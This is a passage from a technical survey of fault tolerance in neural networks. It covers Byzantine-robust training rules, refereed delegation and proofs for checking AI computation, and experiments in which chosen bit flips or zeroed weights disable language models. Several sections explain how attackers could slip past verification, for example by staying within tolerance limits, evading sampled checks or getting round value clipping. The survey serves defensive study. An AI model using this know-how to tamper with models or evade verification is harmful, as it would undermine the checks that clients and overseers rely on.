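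We can derive the formula by following one error. If a neuron in layer l is off by C, the sum that each neuron in the next layer receives is off by at most C · w(l+1). The activation function multiplies this by at most K. Every sound neuron in that layer may then be off, and the layer after it adds up all their errors. Each layer that an error crosses therefore multiplies it by up to K times the layer's width times its largest incoming weight.

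Suppose the 1,000 neurons of the earlier example form the second layer of a two-layer network, K is 1/4, and the weights between the layers are at most 0.1. A first-layer neuron that is off by 2 changes each second-layer sum by up to 0.2 and each second-layer output by up to 0.05. The final output then changes by up to 0.05, which is the whole margin. The same deviation in a second-layer neuron would change the final output by only 0.002, so passing through the second layer multiplies the error's effect by up to 25. If the weights between the layers were at most 0.002, the factor would be at most 0.5, and a first-layer error would change the output less than a second-layer one. These factors multiply across layers, so a factor of 2 per layer increases an error about 1,000 times over ten layers.

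Reducing the weights or the slope makes a network more robust, but a network with smaller weights needs more neurons to reach the same output. A gentler slope also makes each neuron distinguish less sharply between inputs, so training may take longer.

The formula needs only the network's dimensions and weights, so it avoids exhaustive testing, which would be infeasible. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2017), in *On The Robustness of a Neural Network*, give the example of a satellite chip with 150 neurons that may lose 50 of them. A tester would have to try about 2 × 10⁴⁰ combinations of lost neurons on every input.

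The formula is convenient but pessimistic, since it assumes that the largest weights, steepest slopes and worst inputs all coincide. Random crashes do much less damage. El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2019), in *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit*, compare two extremes. If the output is the average of 1,000 neurons that should all send 1, and each crashes with probability 0.001, the output falls by 0.001 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.001. If the output instead depends on a single neuron, it is lost entirely one time in a thousand. They prove that deeper networks can also benefit from averaging if crashes are rare, layers are wide and neighbouring neurons compute similar things. If an opponent chooses which neurons crash, the worst-case formula applies again.

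### How current networks differ

Many networks now use the *rectified linear unit* (ReLU), which outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, so its output has no upper limit. *On The Robustness of a Neural Network* instead uses the largest output that neurons in each layer of the given network produce as the limit. That works for crashes, because a crashed neuron's error is exactly the value it should have sent. But a Byzantine neuron can send a value above that maximum, and with ReLU a huge value from an early layer can pass all the way to the output instead of levelling off at 1.

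Computers limit the size of numbers, but the limits are too high to protect a weighted sum. The largest number in the standard 16-bit format is 65,504. With a weight of 0.001, a neuron that sends this value shifts the output by about 65, far more than the margin of 0.05. To tolerate one such neuron, the network would need weights below 8 × 10⁻⁷ and therefore more than a million neurons. Another 16-bit format, bfloat16, which is common in AI training, goes up to about 3 × 10³⁸. Both formats also have codes for infinity and "not a number", and any sum that includes "not a number" is also "not a number". A designer can impose a useful limit by clipping large values, but the receiving neuron has to do the clipping, because a corrupt sender can't be relied on to apply the limit.

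Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have other components that the 2017 model lacks:

- **Skip connections** add a block's input to its output, so an error passes through even if the block itself would have reduced it. A block that halves errors can then multiply them by up to 1.5. Over ten blocks, halving would shrink an error to a thousandth, whereas a factor of 1.5 enlarges it 58 times.
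- **Normalisation** rescales all the values in a layer together. A common version divides each by the root mean square of them all. If one of 1,000 values becomes enormous, it ends up at about 32 and the others shrink to almost nothing. The output stays bounded, but the information in the other 999 values is gone.
- **Softmax** turns a set of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. If 999 scores are 0 and a corrupt one is 20, the corrupt one gets more than 99.999% of the weight. Transformers use these weights to decide which parts of a text to draw on. They compute the scores by multiplying activations together, so the effect of an error depends on how large the other activations are, and no single K covers all inputs.

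The same reasoning can still give a bound if the activations stay within a known range, but the bound would probably be too large to be useful. The goal is also different when a language model picks the highest-scoring word as its next word. Errors then don't change its choice as long as the error in every score is less than half the gap between the top two scores.

The unit of failure also differs. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui had in mind chips on which each neuron is a physical component, but most networks run on processors that each compute many neurons. If eight processors share the example's 1,000 neurons equally, one corrupt processor controls 125 of them, five times as many as the network tolerates. An opponent may also alter the stored weights, and later experiments measured how much damage that does.

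### Medians and the breakdown point

Unbounded corrupt values can move a weighted sum arbitrarily far, but not the median. Schneider observed that the median of 2f + 1 numbers stays within the range of the uncorrupted ones if at most f are corrupt. The median and the f numbers below it make f + 1 numbers, so at least one of them is uncorrupted, and the median is at least as large as that one. By the same argument with the f numbers above it, the median is no larger than some uncorrupted number.

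If the honest numbers come from identical computations, they are all equal and the median is exactly right. Otherwise, the opponent can move the median, but only within the range of the honest numbers. For example, with honest readings of 19, 20 and 21 degrees, two corrupt readings of a million make the median 21, and two of minus a million make it 19.

Statisticians use the *breakdown point* to describe how much corruption an estimate can survive. *Breakdown and groups* traces the idea to Frank Hampel's work of 1968. Loh's lecture slides, *Robust statistics* (2023), define it as the largest fraction of the data that someone can replace with arbitrary values while the estimate stays bounded. The mean has a breakdown point of 0. For odd n, the median of n numbers has a breakdown point of (n − 1)/(2n), which is 1/3 for three numbers and approaches 1/2 as n grows.

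Some authors instead define the breakdown point as the smallest fraction of bad values that can ruin the estimate. By that definition, the median of three numbers has a breakdown point of 2/3, as a formula in *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators* (2019) implies. Under both definitions, the median of three can withstand one bad value but not two.

An estimate that ignores the data and always returns 20 never breaks down, so a fair comparison includes only estimates that shift with the data, meaning that adding 5 to every reading raises the estimate by 5. No such estimate can tolerate a larger fraction of corrupted readings than the median, because if half the readings are near 20 and the other half are near a million, we can't tell from the readings alone which half is corrupted.

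Loh calls the breakdown point a very rough notion. It indicates when the error can become infinite, but not how large the error is before that. According to El-Mhamdi and colleagues, combining copies of a neural network by the mean takes exponentially more redundancy than combining them by the median.

### One false update during training

The same problem arises when many machines train a model together. The model's behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called *parameters*. In each round, every machine uses its share of the data to estimate the *gradient*, which lists how fast the model's error changes with each parameter. A central server combines these estimates, usually by averaging, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error.

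*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved that averaging fails against a single Byzantine machine. Suppose nine of ten machines send 1 for some parameter, and an opponent controlling the tenth wants the average to be −5. The ten numbers have to add up to −50, so the opponent sends −59. The same calculation works for every parameter at once, and for any weighted sum in which each machine has a non-zero weight. The opponent has to know what the other machines send, which the Byzantine model allows. Values this extreme may be easy to spot, but *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) found that moderate false values can also do significant damage.

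One remedy is to have all the machines compute the gradient from the same data, so that honest answers match and a majority vote is exact. Blanchard and colleagues reject this because it defeats the purpose of dividing the work. If the machines use different data, their honest estimates differ, and the server needs a rule that tolerates those differences.

Yin and colleagues studied two simple rules. The *coordinate-wise median* takes the median separately for each parameter. The *coordinate-wise trimmed mean* discards a fixed fraction of the largest and smallest values for each parameter and averages the rest. With m machines that each hold n data points, and a fraction α of them corrupt, the error of the trimmed mean is of the order

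α/√n + 1/√(nm)

if we ignore logarithms and the number of parameters. They proved that no method can do substantially better for a broad class of problems. The second term is ordinary statistical error, which shrinks as machines join. The first is the cost of corruption, and for a given α it shrinks only if each machine gets more data. With 100 machines, 10,000 data points on each and α = 0.1, both terms are 0.001. With 10,000 machines, the second term falls to 0.0001 and the first is still 0.001.

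Blanchard and colleagues' own rule, *Krum*, picks one of the submitted updates instead of blending them. If at most f of n machines are corrupt, Krum scores each update by the sum of its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and selects the update with the lowest score. The limit on neighbours is necessary because two corrupt machines could control the choice if the score included all the other updates. One could send a very distant update to move the average of all the updates far from the honest ones, and the other could submit a point at that average. Krum would then select that point, because the average has the smallest sum of squared distances to the updates.

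To tolerate f corrupt machines, Krum needs more than 2f + 2 machines in total, and the honest machines' estimates must be fairly accurate. For 20 machines with f = 4, the proof requires the noise in each honest estimate to be less than about a tenth of the gradient's length. If the noise from a single training example is ten times as long as the gradient, each machine has to average over about 9,000 examples per round. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2017) uses another rule, which averages the estimates within groups of machines and then finds the point with the smallest total distance to the group averages. This rule tolerates nearly half the machines being corrupt.

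### Many parameters

The guarantee that the median stays within the honest range applies to single numbers. Suppose there are three machines, all honest, and they send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0). Each coordinate lies within the honest range, but the coordinates of every honest update add up to 1, while those of the median add up to 0.

Yin and colleagues acknowledged that their error rates might not scale optimally with the number of parameters, d. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) notes that without their assumptions about the shape of the noise, the errors of both coordinate-wise rules can be √d times the lowest achievable, or 1,000 times for a model with a million parameters.

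Rules based on distance have a different weakness. If honest updates typically differ by 1 in each of a million parameters, they are about 1,000 apart. A corrupt update can then match an honest one in all but one parameter, be off by 1,000 in that one, and seem no more unusual than the rest. In *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018) built an attack that exploits this kind of leeway and proposed a rule called Bulyan, which reduces the leeway to the order of 1/√d, where d is the number of parameters.

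Discarding outliers and averaging the rest can give little protection when there are many parameters. Donoho and Gasko (1992), in *Breakdown Properties of Location Estimates Based on Halfspace Depth and Projected Outlyingness*, found that various such methods, designed to give the same answer in any coordinate system, have a breakdown point of at most 1/(d + 1), where d is the number of parameters. For 99 parameters, this is 1%. The coordinate-wise median avoids this limit because it depends on the choice of coordinates.

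### Machines with different data

Honest updates also differ when the machines hold different kinds of data, such as the text people type on their own phones. An unusual but honest update may then look like an attack.

Suppose 16 of 20 machines send 0 and four send 1, and the server is told that up to four machines are corrupt. If the four that sent 1 are corrupt, every honest machine sent 0, and any reasonable rule should output 0. But four of the machines that sent 0 may be corrupt instead, and then the honest average is 0.25. The server receives the same numbers in both cases, so a rule that gets the first case right is off by 0.25 in the second.

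Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, measure this weakness with a *robustness coefficient*, κ*. It is the largest possible value of the squared distance between a rule's output and the honest average, divided by the variance of the honest updates. The example generalises to show that κ* is at least f/(n − 2f) for every rule. They also gave the first proof that *MultiKrum*, which averages several of the updates with the lowest Krum scores and which practitioners often prefer to Krum, has a finite κ*. Their formulas give these values for 20 machines with f = 4:

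| Rule | κ* is at least | κ* is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Any rule | 0.33 | – |
| Krum | 1.29 | 7.77 |
| MultiKrum, averaging 16 updates | 1.33 | 4.43 |

The lower bound for MultiKrum comes from an attack in which twelve honest machines send 0, four honest machines with unusual data send −1, and four corrupt machines send 0.99. MultiKrum discards the four updates furthest from the others, which are the honest −1s, and keeps all four corrupt ones. It outputs about 0.25, while the honest average is −0.25. The median would output 0, which is half as far from the honest average.

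Differences in the data can also reduce the number of corrupt machines that training can survive. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, describe the differences with two numbers. G measures how much the honest gradients disagree even where their average is zero, and B measures how much the disagreement grows as the average gradient gets longer. They proved that no algorithm can give a useful guarantee unless the corrupt fraction is below 1/(2 + B²). This is one half if B is 0, one third if B is 1 and only one sixth if B is 2. Below that limit, the error is still at least proportional to

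f · G² / (n − (2 + B²)f)

With 20 machines and B = 1, the fraction in front of G² is 0.5 for four corrupt machines and 3 for six, the most that can be tolerated.

Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, determined which of these errors the standard training method can avoid when it uses any rule that satisfies a bound κ of the same kind. Random noise in the gradients and differences between the machines' data both cause errors that longer training doesn't remove. The machines can eliminate the error from noise by sending a running average of their recent gradients instead of the latest one. The error from differences in the data remains, on the order of κG²/(1 − κB²), and Ruan and colleagues proved that these methods cannot reduce it further. When κ has its smallest possible value, f/(n − 2f), this expression matches Allouah and colleagues' lower bound.

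These limits all apply to a server that has only the submitted updates to work with. Ruan and colleagues mention other methods, in which the server scores each update using clean data of its own. Such data are often unavailable, but a server that has them may not need an honest majority, because it can test each update directly.

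## Proofs for a corrupted majority when answers can be checked

A reader who can only compare answers cannot tell which one is right when most copies can be corrupt. Suppose three of five copies report 7 and two report 9. The reader sees the same reports whether the three copies are corrupt or the two are. If the reader can test answers, one sound copy is enough, because the reader can try each answer in turn and keep the first that passes.

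The test has to take much less work than the computation, or the reader might as well do the computation instead. It also has to run on something the adversary doesn't control.

### Testing a product with a random vector

In 1977, Rūsiņš Freivalds published a fast test for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the computation in a neural network. Suppose someone claims that C is the product of two n × n matrices, A and B. Computing the product by the standard method takes about n³ multiplications. To test the claim, we pick a vector r whose entries are randomly 0 or 1, compute Br and then A(Br), and compare the result with Cr. This takes about 3n² multiplications, and a correct C always passes.

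If C is wrong, the matrix D = AB − C has a nonzero entry, say in row j and column k. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives a short proof that the test will probably detect the error. If every entry of r except the k-th is fixed, entry j of Dr has one value when the k-th entry is 0 and a different value when it is 1, so at most one of the two values can be zero. Each trial therefore misses the error with probability at most 1/2, and the probability that 20 independent trials all miss it is less than one in a million.

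With n = 10,000, computing the product takes 10¹² multiplications, while 20 trials take 6 × 10⁹, about 170 times fewer. Recomputing 20 random entries of C would take even fewer, but if only one of the 100 million entries is wrong, the chance of finding it is one in five million. The random vector is more likely to catch the error because it includes each column of C in the comparison with probability 1/2.

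The test works no matter how many entries of C are wrong or how large the errors are. But r must stay secret until C is fixed, because an adversary who knows r can construct a wrong C that passes.

*Maverick* (2026) describes a version of the test for arithmetic modulo a prime p, where a single trial misses an error with probability at most 1/p. It also points out that the test saves no work for multiplying a matrix by a single vector, because checking the product takes as much work as computing it. A language model writing for one user does mostly this kind of multiplication, but a checker who waits for the finished text can stack the vectors for all its words into a matrix, and the test then saves work again.

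### Settling a dispute between two copies

Most programs have no such shortcut. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) gives a general method called *refereed delegation*, which finds the right answer as long as one of the servers running the program is honest.

Suppose two servers run a program of 2³⁰ steps, about a billion, and report different results. They started from the same state, so their states must first differ at some step. The referee asks both for their state at the halfway point. If the states match, the first difference is in the second half of the run; otherwise, it is in the first half. Repeating this halves the range each time, so after 30 rounds the referee has found a single step before which the servers agree and after which they don't. It recomputes only that step and rejects any server that got it wrong. The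 referee never rejects an honest server, whatever the other one claims. With more servers, the referee can settle disputes in pairs until one answer remains.

The states may be many gigabytes, so the servers send *hashes* instead. A hash is a short fingerprint that commits a server to a state, because nobody can feasibly find another state with the same hash. The server can later reveal only the parts of memory that the disputed step uses and prove that they belong to that state. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) calculates that the referee's effort therefore grows only with the logarithms of the number of steps and the size of the memory.

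The guarantee rests on four assumptions:

- Every step is deterministic, so honest servers always reach the same state.
- The servers commit to their intermediate states and can reproduce them on request.
- The adversary cannot corrupt the referee.
- At least one server is honest and can reach the referee in time. In a later system of this kind, by Yao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *TAO*, a party that misses a deadline loses the round, so an attacker might win by blocking the honest party's connection.

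Suppose an attacker corrupts each of five servers independently with probability 0.3. A majority is corrupt 16% of the time, but all five are corrupt only 0.24% of the time. If one attack captures all five, however, they can return the same wrong answer, and the referee never examines it because there is no dispute.

The referee is the kind of small mechanism that Ngo wanted to do without. But it is much easier to protect than the whole computation, and the client can act as its own referee.

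### When most workers are corrupt

In refereed delegation, every server runs the whole program. *Supervised Distributed Computing* (Augustine, Hillebrandt and colleagues, 2026) instead divides a computation into a graph of tasks and spreads them over many workers, most of which may be corrupt.

In this model, a *supervisor* knows the graph and assigns the workers, a *source* holds the input, and a *target* collects the result. All three are reliable. Each worker the supervisor draws is corrupt with probability at most β, which can be any constant below 1. Corrupt workers can collude and know everything about the system except the supervisor's future random choices. The model assumes that honest workers can check the output of every task with little computation, as they can for tasks such as matrix multiplication and sorting.

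A simple design would give each task enough workers that at least one is almost certainly honest. Every worker sends its output to all the workers on the next tasks, who test what they receive and use any output that passes. With a million tasks and β = 0.9, assigning 263 workers to each task leaves less than a one-in-a-million chance that some task has no honest worker. But about 26 of the 263 workers on each task are honest, and they all do the same work.

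Augustine and colleagues avoid this waste by starting the workers on each task one at a time. A new worker first requests the output from recent workers on the same task and tests what it receives. If one output passes, the worker keeps it for the tasks that follow. Otherwise, it collects and tests outputs from workers on the preceding tasks. If it then has a correct copy of every input, it does the task itself.

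The target provably receives the correct result with high probability: for n tasks, the chance of failure shrinks at least as fast as a fixed power of 1/n. Honest workers carry out each task 1 + o(1) times on average, which approaches 1 as n grows. If the longest path has D tasks and no task has more than d inputs or d successors, the computation finishes in O(D · log d · log log n + log n) rounds. The supervisor still has to assign on the order of log n workers to each task, and honest workers spend extra effort on communication and tests.

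*Supervised Distributed Computing* (2025), an earlier paper by three members of the group, could handle a corrupt fraction of at most 1/12 for a simple chain of tasks. For general graphs the limit was below 1%, even with only two inputs per task.

The new result is compatible with the theorem that no large circuit survives a fixed fraction of short-circuited gates placed anywhere, because it relies on tests that take little computation and on assigning workers to tasks at random. The random assignment is essential because an adversary that could choose where its workers went could fill every place on one task and stop the computation. Augustine and colleagues suggest that a group of machines could act as the supervisor if few enough of them are corrupt, which would again require an honest majority, but only within that group.

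### Disputes over training runs

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapted refereed delegation to neural networks. When two companies train the same model and get different weights, the referee finds the first training step where their results differ. It then finds the first operation in that step's computation graph, such as a matrix multiplication, where the outputs differ. Recomputing this one operation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

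Hashing and storing the model after every step would take a lot of computation and disk space. Each trainer can instead save, say, 20 checkpoints. If a dispute arises, each trainer re-runs only the disputed twentieth with 20 finer checkpoints, repeating this to narrow the dispute further. The repeated work adds up to less than 6% of the original run. If all the trainers are dishonest and give different results, the referee exposes all but one and accepts the remaining trainer's wrong result.

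### When honest copies disagree

Honest copies of a neural network often don't produce identical bits. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions affects the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Different chips add in different orders. The same chip may also change the order with the *batch size* (the number of requests it processes together), which depends on how busy the server is.

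*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) reports an experiment in which a language model answered the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, always choosing the highest-scoring next token (a word or piece of a word). The 1,000 runs produced 80 different answers. All the runs matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The most common answer appeared only 78 times, so a vote on the exact text would have produced no majority even though every run was honest. A referee could also reject an honest copy because the referee's chip rounds differently.

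The most direct remedy is to fix the order of additions. Thinking Machines rewrote the relevant operations so that batch size no longer affected them, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, this raised the running time from 26 to 42 seconds. Arun and colleagues built a library that also fixes the order across different chips. It made an 8-billion-parameter model take about twice as long to run. The library supports only one processor per trainer, but training a large model takes many.

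*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) records the conditions of a run instead of changing the software. Runs matched bit for bit when they used the same processor type, weights, software versions, batch size and division of work across processors. Cankaya also wrote an emulator for ordinary processors that exactly reproduced the results of several NVIDIA chips, except for operations that add numbers in whatever order they arrive. These operations have become rare in running models but are more common in training, which Cankaya didn't test.

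Integer addition gives the same result in any order, so *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) converts models to integer arithmetic and checks repeat runs by comparing their hashes. The conversion changes the model slightly.

Yao and colleagues accept small differences between results. Their referee narrows a dispute to one operation and checks whether its result lies within the largest rounding error the arithmetic standard allows. These limits are loose, and attacks that stayed within them changed the output of one language model up to 2.4% of the time. Limits based on measurements of real chips are 100 to 1,000 times tighter, and no attack succeeded within them. But applying the tighter limits to the disputed operation requires a vote by a committee with an honest majority.

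*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) compares a provider's text with what a trusted copy of the model would have written using the same random seed. Over 98% of tokens match when the provider is honest, and 300 tokens are enough to detect a provider that has compressed the model's weights to 4 bits. A single altered token is much harder to tell from rounding noise.

Tolerances can also let an opponent tamper without being detected. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) found that honestly compressing one model on different systems produced three different files. A verifier who must allow for such variation may miss tampering that affects less than 0.02% to 0.2% of the weights.

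### Proofs from a single provider

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that a company with secret weights may offer no independent copy for comparison. The company can instead attach a cryptographic proof to each answer, which protects the client even if all the company's machines are corrupt. Such proofs express the computation as equations and test random combinations of them, much as Freivalds's random vector tests a whole matrix at once.

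In early 2025, Arun and colleagues estimated that proving a computation took at least 10,000 times as much work as running it. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) reduced that to between 41 and 50 times. One graphics processor proves a run of 4,096 tokens through a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds, and a verifier without the weights checks the proof in 19 seconds on one processor core. The proof applies to an integer version of the model, whose top choice for the next token matches the original's only 86.3% of the time. Enough proofs would also leak the weights, so Solberg recommends the system for models whose weights are public. FlashProve, an Anthropic system that Solberg describes, hides the weights and handles a 400-billion-parameter model, but it doesn't check how tokens are randomly sampled.

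Song's system needs less computation because it proves only a random sample of the steps, in the model's normal arithmetic. At the default settings, a provider can skip just under half of the computation for every answer, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass. Reducing both limits to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073. Song designed these limits to catch providers who save money by running a cheaper model, so an opponent who wants to change one sentence can stay well within them.

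Re-running a random sample of whole answers has the same weakness. Cankaya calculates that 3,200 samples have a 96% chance of catching a provider who misreports 0.1% of its records. If only one record in a million is false, the chance is about 0.3%. *SciCheck* (2026) applies sampling to training. The trainer commits to its checkpoints before a random number determines which segments the verifier re-runs. If the verifier re-runs 100 of 10,000 segments, a single false segment goes undetected 99% of the time.

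### Faithful runs of a bad model

Refereed delegation and proofs of inference check whether the computation that ran matches the one specified. If an attacker altered the weights before the company committed to them, every honest copy gives the altered model's answer, the referee has no dispute to settle, and the proof is valid. A check on training can show that the weights came from the stated data and procedure, but the data may be poisoned.

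Freivalds's test doesn't have this problem, because it checks the answer against the question and doesn't depend on which program produced the answer. But it needs an exact definition of a right answer, which a request for medical advice or a business plan doesn't have. *Refereed Learning* (2025) studies a case in between, in which two competing provers, one of them honest, help a weaker verifier judge the properties of a model whose inner workings the verifier can't see. The known protocols for refereed delegation don't appear to apply directly to this case.

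## Experiments that damage or poison neural networks

A network that is more accurate than its task requires can tolerate some damage, and most trained networks have more weights than they seem to need. Researchers have tested how much protection this spare capacity gives by switching off neurons, flipping bits in calculations or stored weights, and adding harmful examples to training data. Networks often keep working after random damage, though some trials end in complete failure. An attacker who chooses the damage can ruin a model with billions of weights by flipping a single bit.

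### Random damage

El Mhamdi and colleagues tested their theory on small networks that recognise handwritten digits. In networks with one layer of 48 neurons, they switched off every set of up to five neurons and measured the error on 60,000 images. This took about 10¹¹ runs and two months. The average error stayed below the value given by the Forward Error Propagation formula when it was modified to use average weights instead of the largest ones.

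The researchers trained some of the networks with *dropout*, which switches off random neurons during training so that the network can't rely on any one of them. According to the formula, only the networks trained with dropout could lose three neurons and keep their average error under 0.15. With more dropout, the measured error was further below the formula's value.

The worst error can be much larger than the average. In random networks of 16 ReLU neurons, when the most damaging crashes were chosen for each input, the error on the worst input was about 100 times the average over all inputs.

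Researchers test language models by injecting random faults and counting the failures. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) describes 4,000 runs on each of several models, with random bits flipped during the calculation. On average, 21.7% of runs were abnormal after one flip and 85.6% after eight. If each flip independently had a 21.7% chance of making a run abnormal, eight flips would do so with probability 1 − 0.783⁸, or 85.9%. The close match suggests that a minority of flips are harmful by themselves. If small errors instead added up until they exhausted the network's spare capacity, the rate should climb faster.

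*Rotated Robustness* (2026) found a similar pattern for stored weights. Each of 500 trials on OPT-125M, a small language model with 8-bit weights, flipped three in every 10,000 bits at random. This changed about one weight in 400, or roughly 200,000 in all. In most trials, the model's *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens it is choosing between, stayed close to normal. In 26 trials it rose above 100, and in the worst it reached 6,442. The paper also identified single bit flips that could cause such a collapse.

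In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) studied where random faults do the most harm, using three language models and 13 tasks. The models were most vulnerable while processing the prompt and choosing the first token of the answer, on which all later tokens build. Layers that turn many values into fewer amplified errors, while layers that do the opposite reduced them. Errors that began in the early part of a network tended to fade. In 16-bit numbers, a few bits largely determined how severe the damage was.

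### Chosen damage

An opponent who has a copy of the weights can search in advance for bits that do harm when flipped. *BitFlipScope* (2025) summarises earlier experiments of this kind. In one set of 11 network designs, 2 to 24 flips were enough to compromise a model.

Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025), in *SBFA*, usually needed only one. They tested seven language models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights on a general-knowledge exam with four options per question, and on a task that asks whether a text is positive or negative. When the weights were 16-bit numbers, one flip reduced the accuracy of every model to 0% on both tests. Here are some of the results, with exam scores in the rows from Guo and colleagues:

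| Network | Bits flipped | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (images) | 13 | 69.8% | 0.1% | *BitFlipScope* |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, 8-bit | 3 | 67.3% | 0% | *BitFlipScope* |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 16-bit | 1 | 68% | 0% | Guo and colleagues |
| Qwen3-14B, 16-bit | 1 | 77% | 0% | Guo and colleagues |
| Gemma 3 12B, 16-bit | 1 | 72% | 0% | Guo and colleagues |
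| Gemma 3 12B, 8-bit | 5 | 64% | 4% | Guo and colleagues |

Qwen3-14B stores its weights in about 237 billion bits. Guessing would score 25% on the exam, so a score of 0% probably means the model no longer gave usable answers. The fall from 77% to 0% is far too large to be luck, even though Guo and colleagues used only 100 questions per test and reported the best of three searches.

Some models are much less fragile than others. Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, compared several methods of choosing which bits to flip. They used each method to choose 64 bits per model, then flipped those bits one at a time in 8-bit versions of the weights. With one method, 62 of the 64 flips reduced Mistral-7B's accuracy by at least half. Nearly all of that method's flips reduced Llama-2-7B's accuracy by between a tenth and a half,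 but none reduced Gemma-2-2B's by as much as a tenth. For Gemma-2-2B, only three of the bits chosen by the most effective other method halved the accuracy when flipped.

Many of the bit flips made a model give the same output, such as a blank line, to most questions. An operator could watch for that, but about half of one method's flips on Mistral-7B at least halved the model's accuracy without causing such repetition. Flips at the same positions also damaged image-handling models built on these language models, so an attacker could search a public model for damaging flips and then attack a private model derived from it. Wang and colleagues changed the bits in software and did not study how an attacker would reach them in a running computer's memory.

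### Why one bit can be enough

A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent that sets its scale, and a string of digits. In the standard 16-bit format, flipping the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. Guo and colleagues give the example of a weight of 0.5, which becomes 32,768. In bfloat16, the 16-bit format they used in their experiments, the same flip turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

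Flipping the highest exponent bit of a 16-bit weight can in effect turn the neuron that uses it into a Byzantine neuron with unbounded output. A random flip hits that bit only one time in 16, and flipping most of the other bits does much less damage, but an attacker can choose that bit every time.

But enormous values can't be the whole explanation, because one flip was still enough when Guo and colleagues considered only flips that keep the changed weight within the range of the other weights in its layer. This is likely because trained networks depend very heavily on a few of their weights.

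In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) set to zero a handful of weights that earlier researchers had identified as critical. This is like a crash fault, since a weight of zero passes nothing on. The perplexity of OLMo-1B rose 3,663-fold, and its accuracy on a four-option science test fell from 61% to 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, but accuracy on the same test fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. On this test, the model's answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability. A model can still rank the correct option first fairly often when it can no longer write sensible text, so multiple-choice scores may understate the damage.

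Critical weights produce very large activations that the rest of the network relies on. In OLMo-1B, the same nine weights caused the largest activations in all 1,000 text samples tested. But large weights aren't always critical. When Subramanian and colleagues removed weights from five other models based only on their size, they measured no effect.

These results fit the theory, in which the largest weights and activations set the bound, better than the idea that a large network must be robust. A large language model has a lot of spare capacity on average, but it may have no substitute for a few particular weights.

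### Limiting the size of values

*A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (2020) introduces Ranger, which clips the values in selected layers to limits set beforehand. In tests on eight networks with random, temporary faults, Ranger reduced the share of faults that silently corrupted the output from 14.92% to 0.44% in image classifiers and from 23.76% to 2.49% in networks for self-driving cars. It did not reduce accuracy when there were no faults, and it added about half a percent to the running time.

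Ranger therefore stopped about 97% of the harmful faults in the first group of networks and 90% in the second. The rest presumably caused errors within the allowed range. A network that outputs a number, such as a steering angle, may be more sensitive to these errors than one that only has to rank the right label first.

An attacker can evade this kind of protection. A check on the weights would catch a jump from 0.5 to 32,768, but it would miss Guo and colleagues' bit flips, which keep the weights within their normal range. Limits on activations can't restore a missing value, as when a critical weight becomes zero. They also can't be very tight in a model that needs a few very large activations to work.

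Number formats can also limit how much a bit flip changes a weight. An 8-bit integer has no exponent, so a flip can change a weight by at most about the size of the largest weight in the same group. If that largest weight is 1, flipping the top bit turns 0.5 into roughly −0.5. This limit helps somewhat, since Guo and colleagues could ruin a model with one flip in all 14 tests on 16-bit weights, but in only 11 of 14 when flips were restricted to 8-bit weights. The other three tests took three to seven flips.

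However, the software they used to convert models to 8 bits leaves some small groups of parameters in a 16-bit format. When they allowed flips in those parameters too, one flip was again enough in all 14 tests. A designer who relies on the 8-bit format for protection has to convert every parameter, even the groups too small to affect the model's size.

Huang and colleagues propose four inexpensive remedies for random faults:

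- using different number formats in different parts of the model
- adding checksums only to the layers that don't dampen errors
- generating the first token twice and comparing the results
- putting more worked examples in the prompt

Generating a token twice can catch a temporary fault in one of the two calculations, but not an altered weight, which leads to the same wrong token both times. A majority vote among three copies of the whole network, kept in separate memories, would override one copy with an altered weight, provided that the opponent can reach only one of them.

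### Models trained on separate data

An opponent can also add harmful examples to the data before training, which researchers call *data poisoning*. Voting among copies trained on the same poisoned data gives no protection.

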